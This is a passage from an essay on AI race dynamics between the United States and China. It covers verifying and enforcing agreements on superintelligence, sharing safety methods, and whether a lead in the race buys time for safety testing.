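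Verification will probably get harder with time. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so counting data centers may work for some years but not indefinitely.

Researchers also disagree about how to punish a state that breaks an agreement. Katzke and Futerman think fear of the resulting race would be punishment enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want much stronger enforcement, possibly severe economic sanctions, but admit that there are few concrete proposals. Stronger enforcement is the wiser approach, since a government that did not fear a race would not be deterred by the prospect of one.

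Countries can share safety research without inspections. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have hurt Americans too. The same reasoning applies to methods for keeping AI under control. But safer racing is also more tempting. In the worked example, if better methods cut a racing winner's risk of catastrophe from 15% to 5%, the value of C below which each state should race whatever the other does rises from 2 to about 8.

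### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the danger of losing control of AI is a reason to race. He claims that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" (quoted in Rendall et al.), because the leader can use part of its lead to work on safety. A country six months ahead could devote four of those months to testing and still finish first, while one a week ahead could not.

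The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports part of this, because a leader that is further ahead can take more precautions and still stay ahead. But the model takes the lead as given, whereas a real country has to gain it by moving faster, and its rival may speed up in response. If both double their pace, the gap in months may stay the same while each month brings twice as much progress to check.

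The leader must also choose to use its lead to make superintelligence safe. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, since it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. Aschenbrenner's plan further assumes that China would not attack while America was ahead and would accept the safety rules America then offered.

The case for using an existing lead is therefore stronger than the case for racing to extend it. Washington could require labs to use part of their lead to run safety tests, without waiting for an agreement with China.
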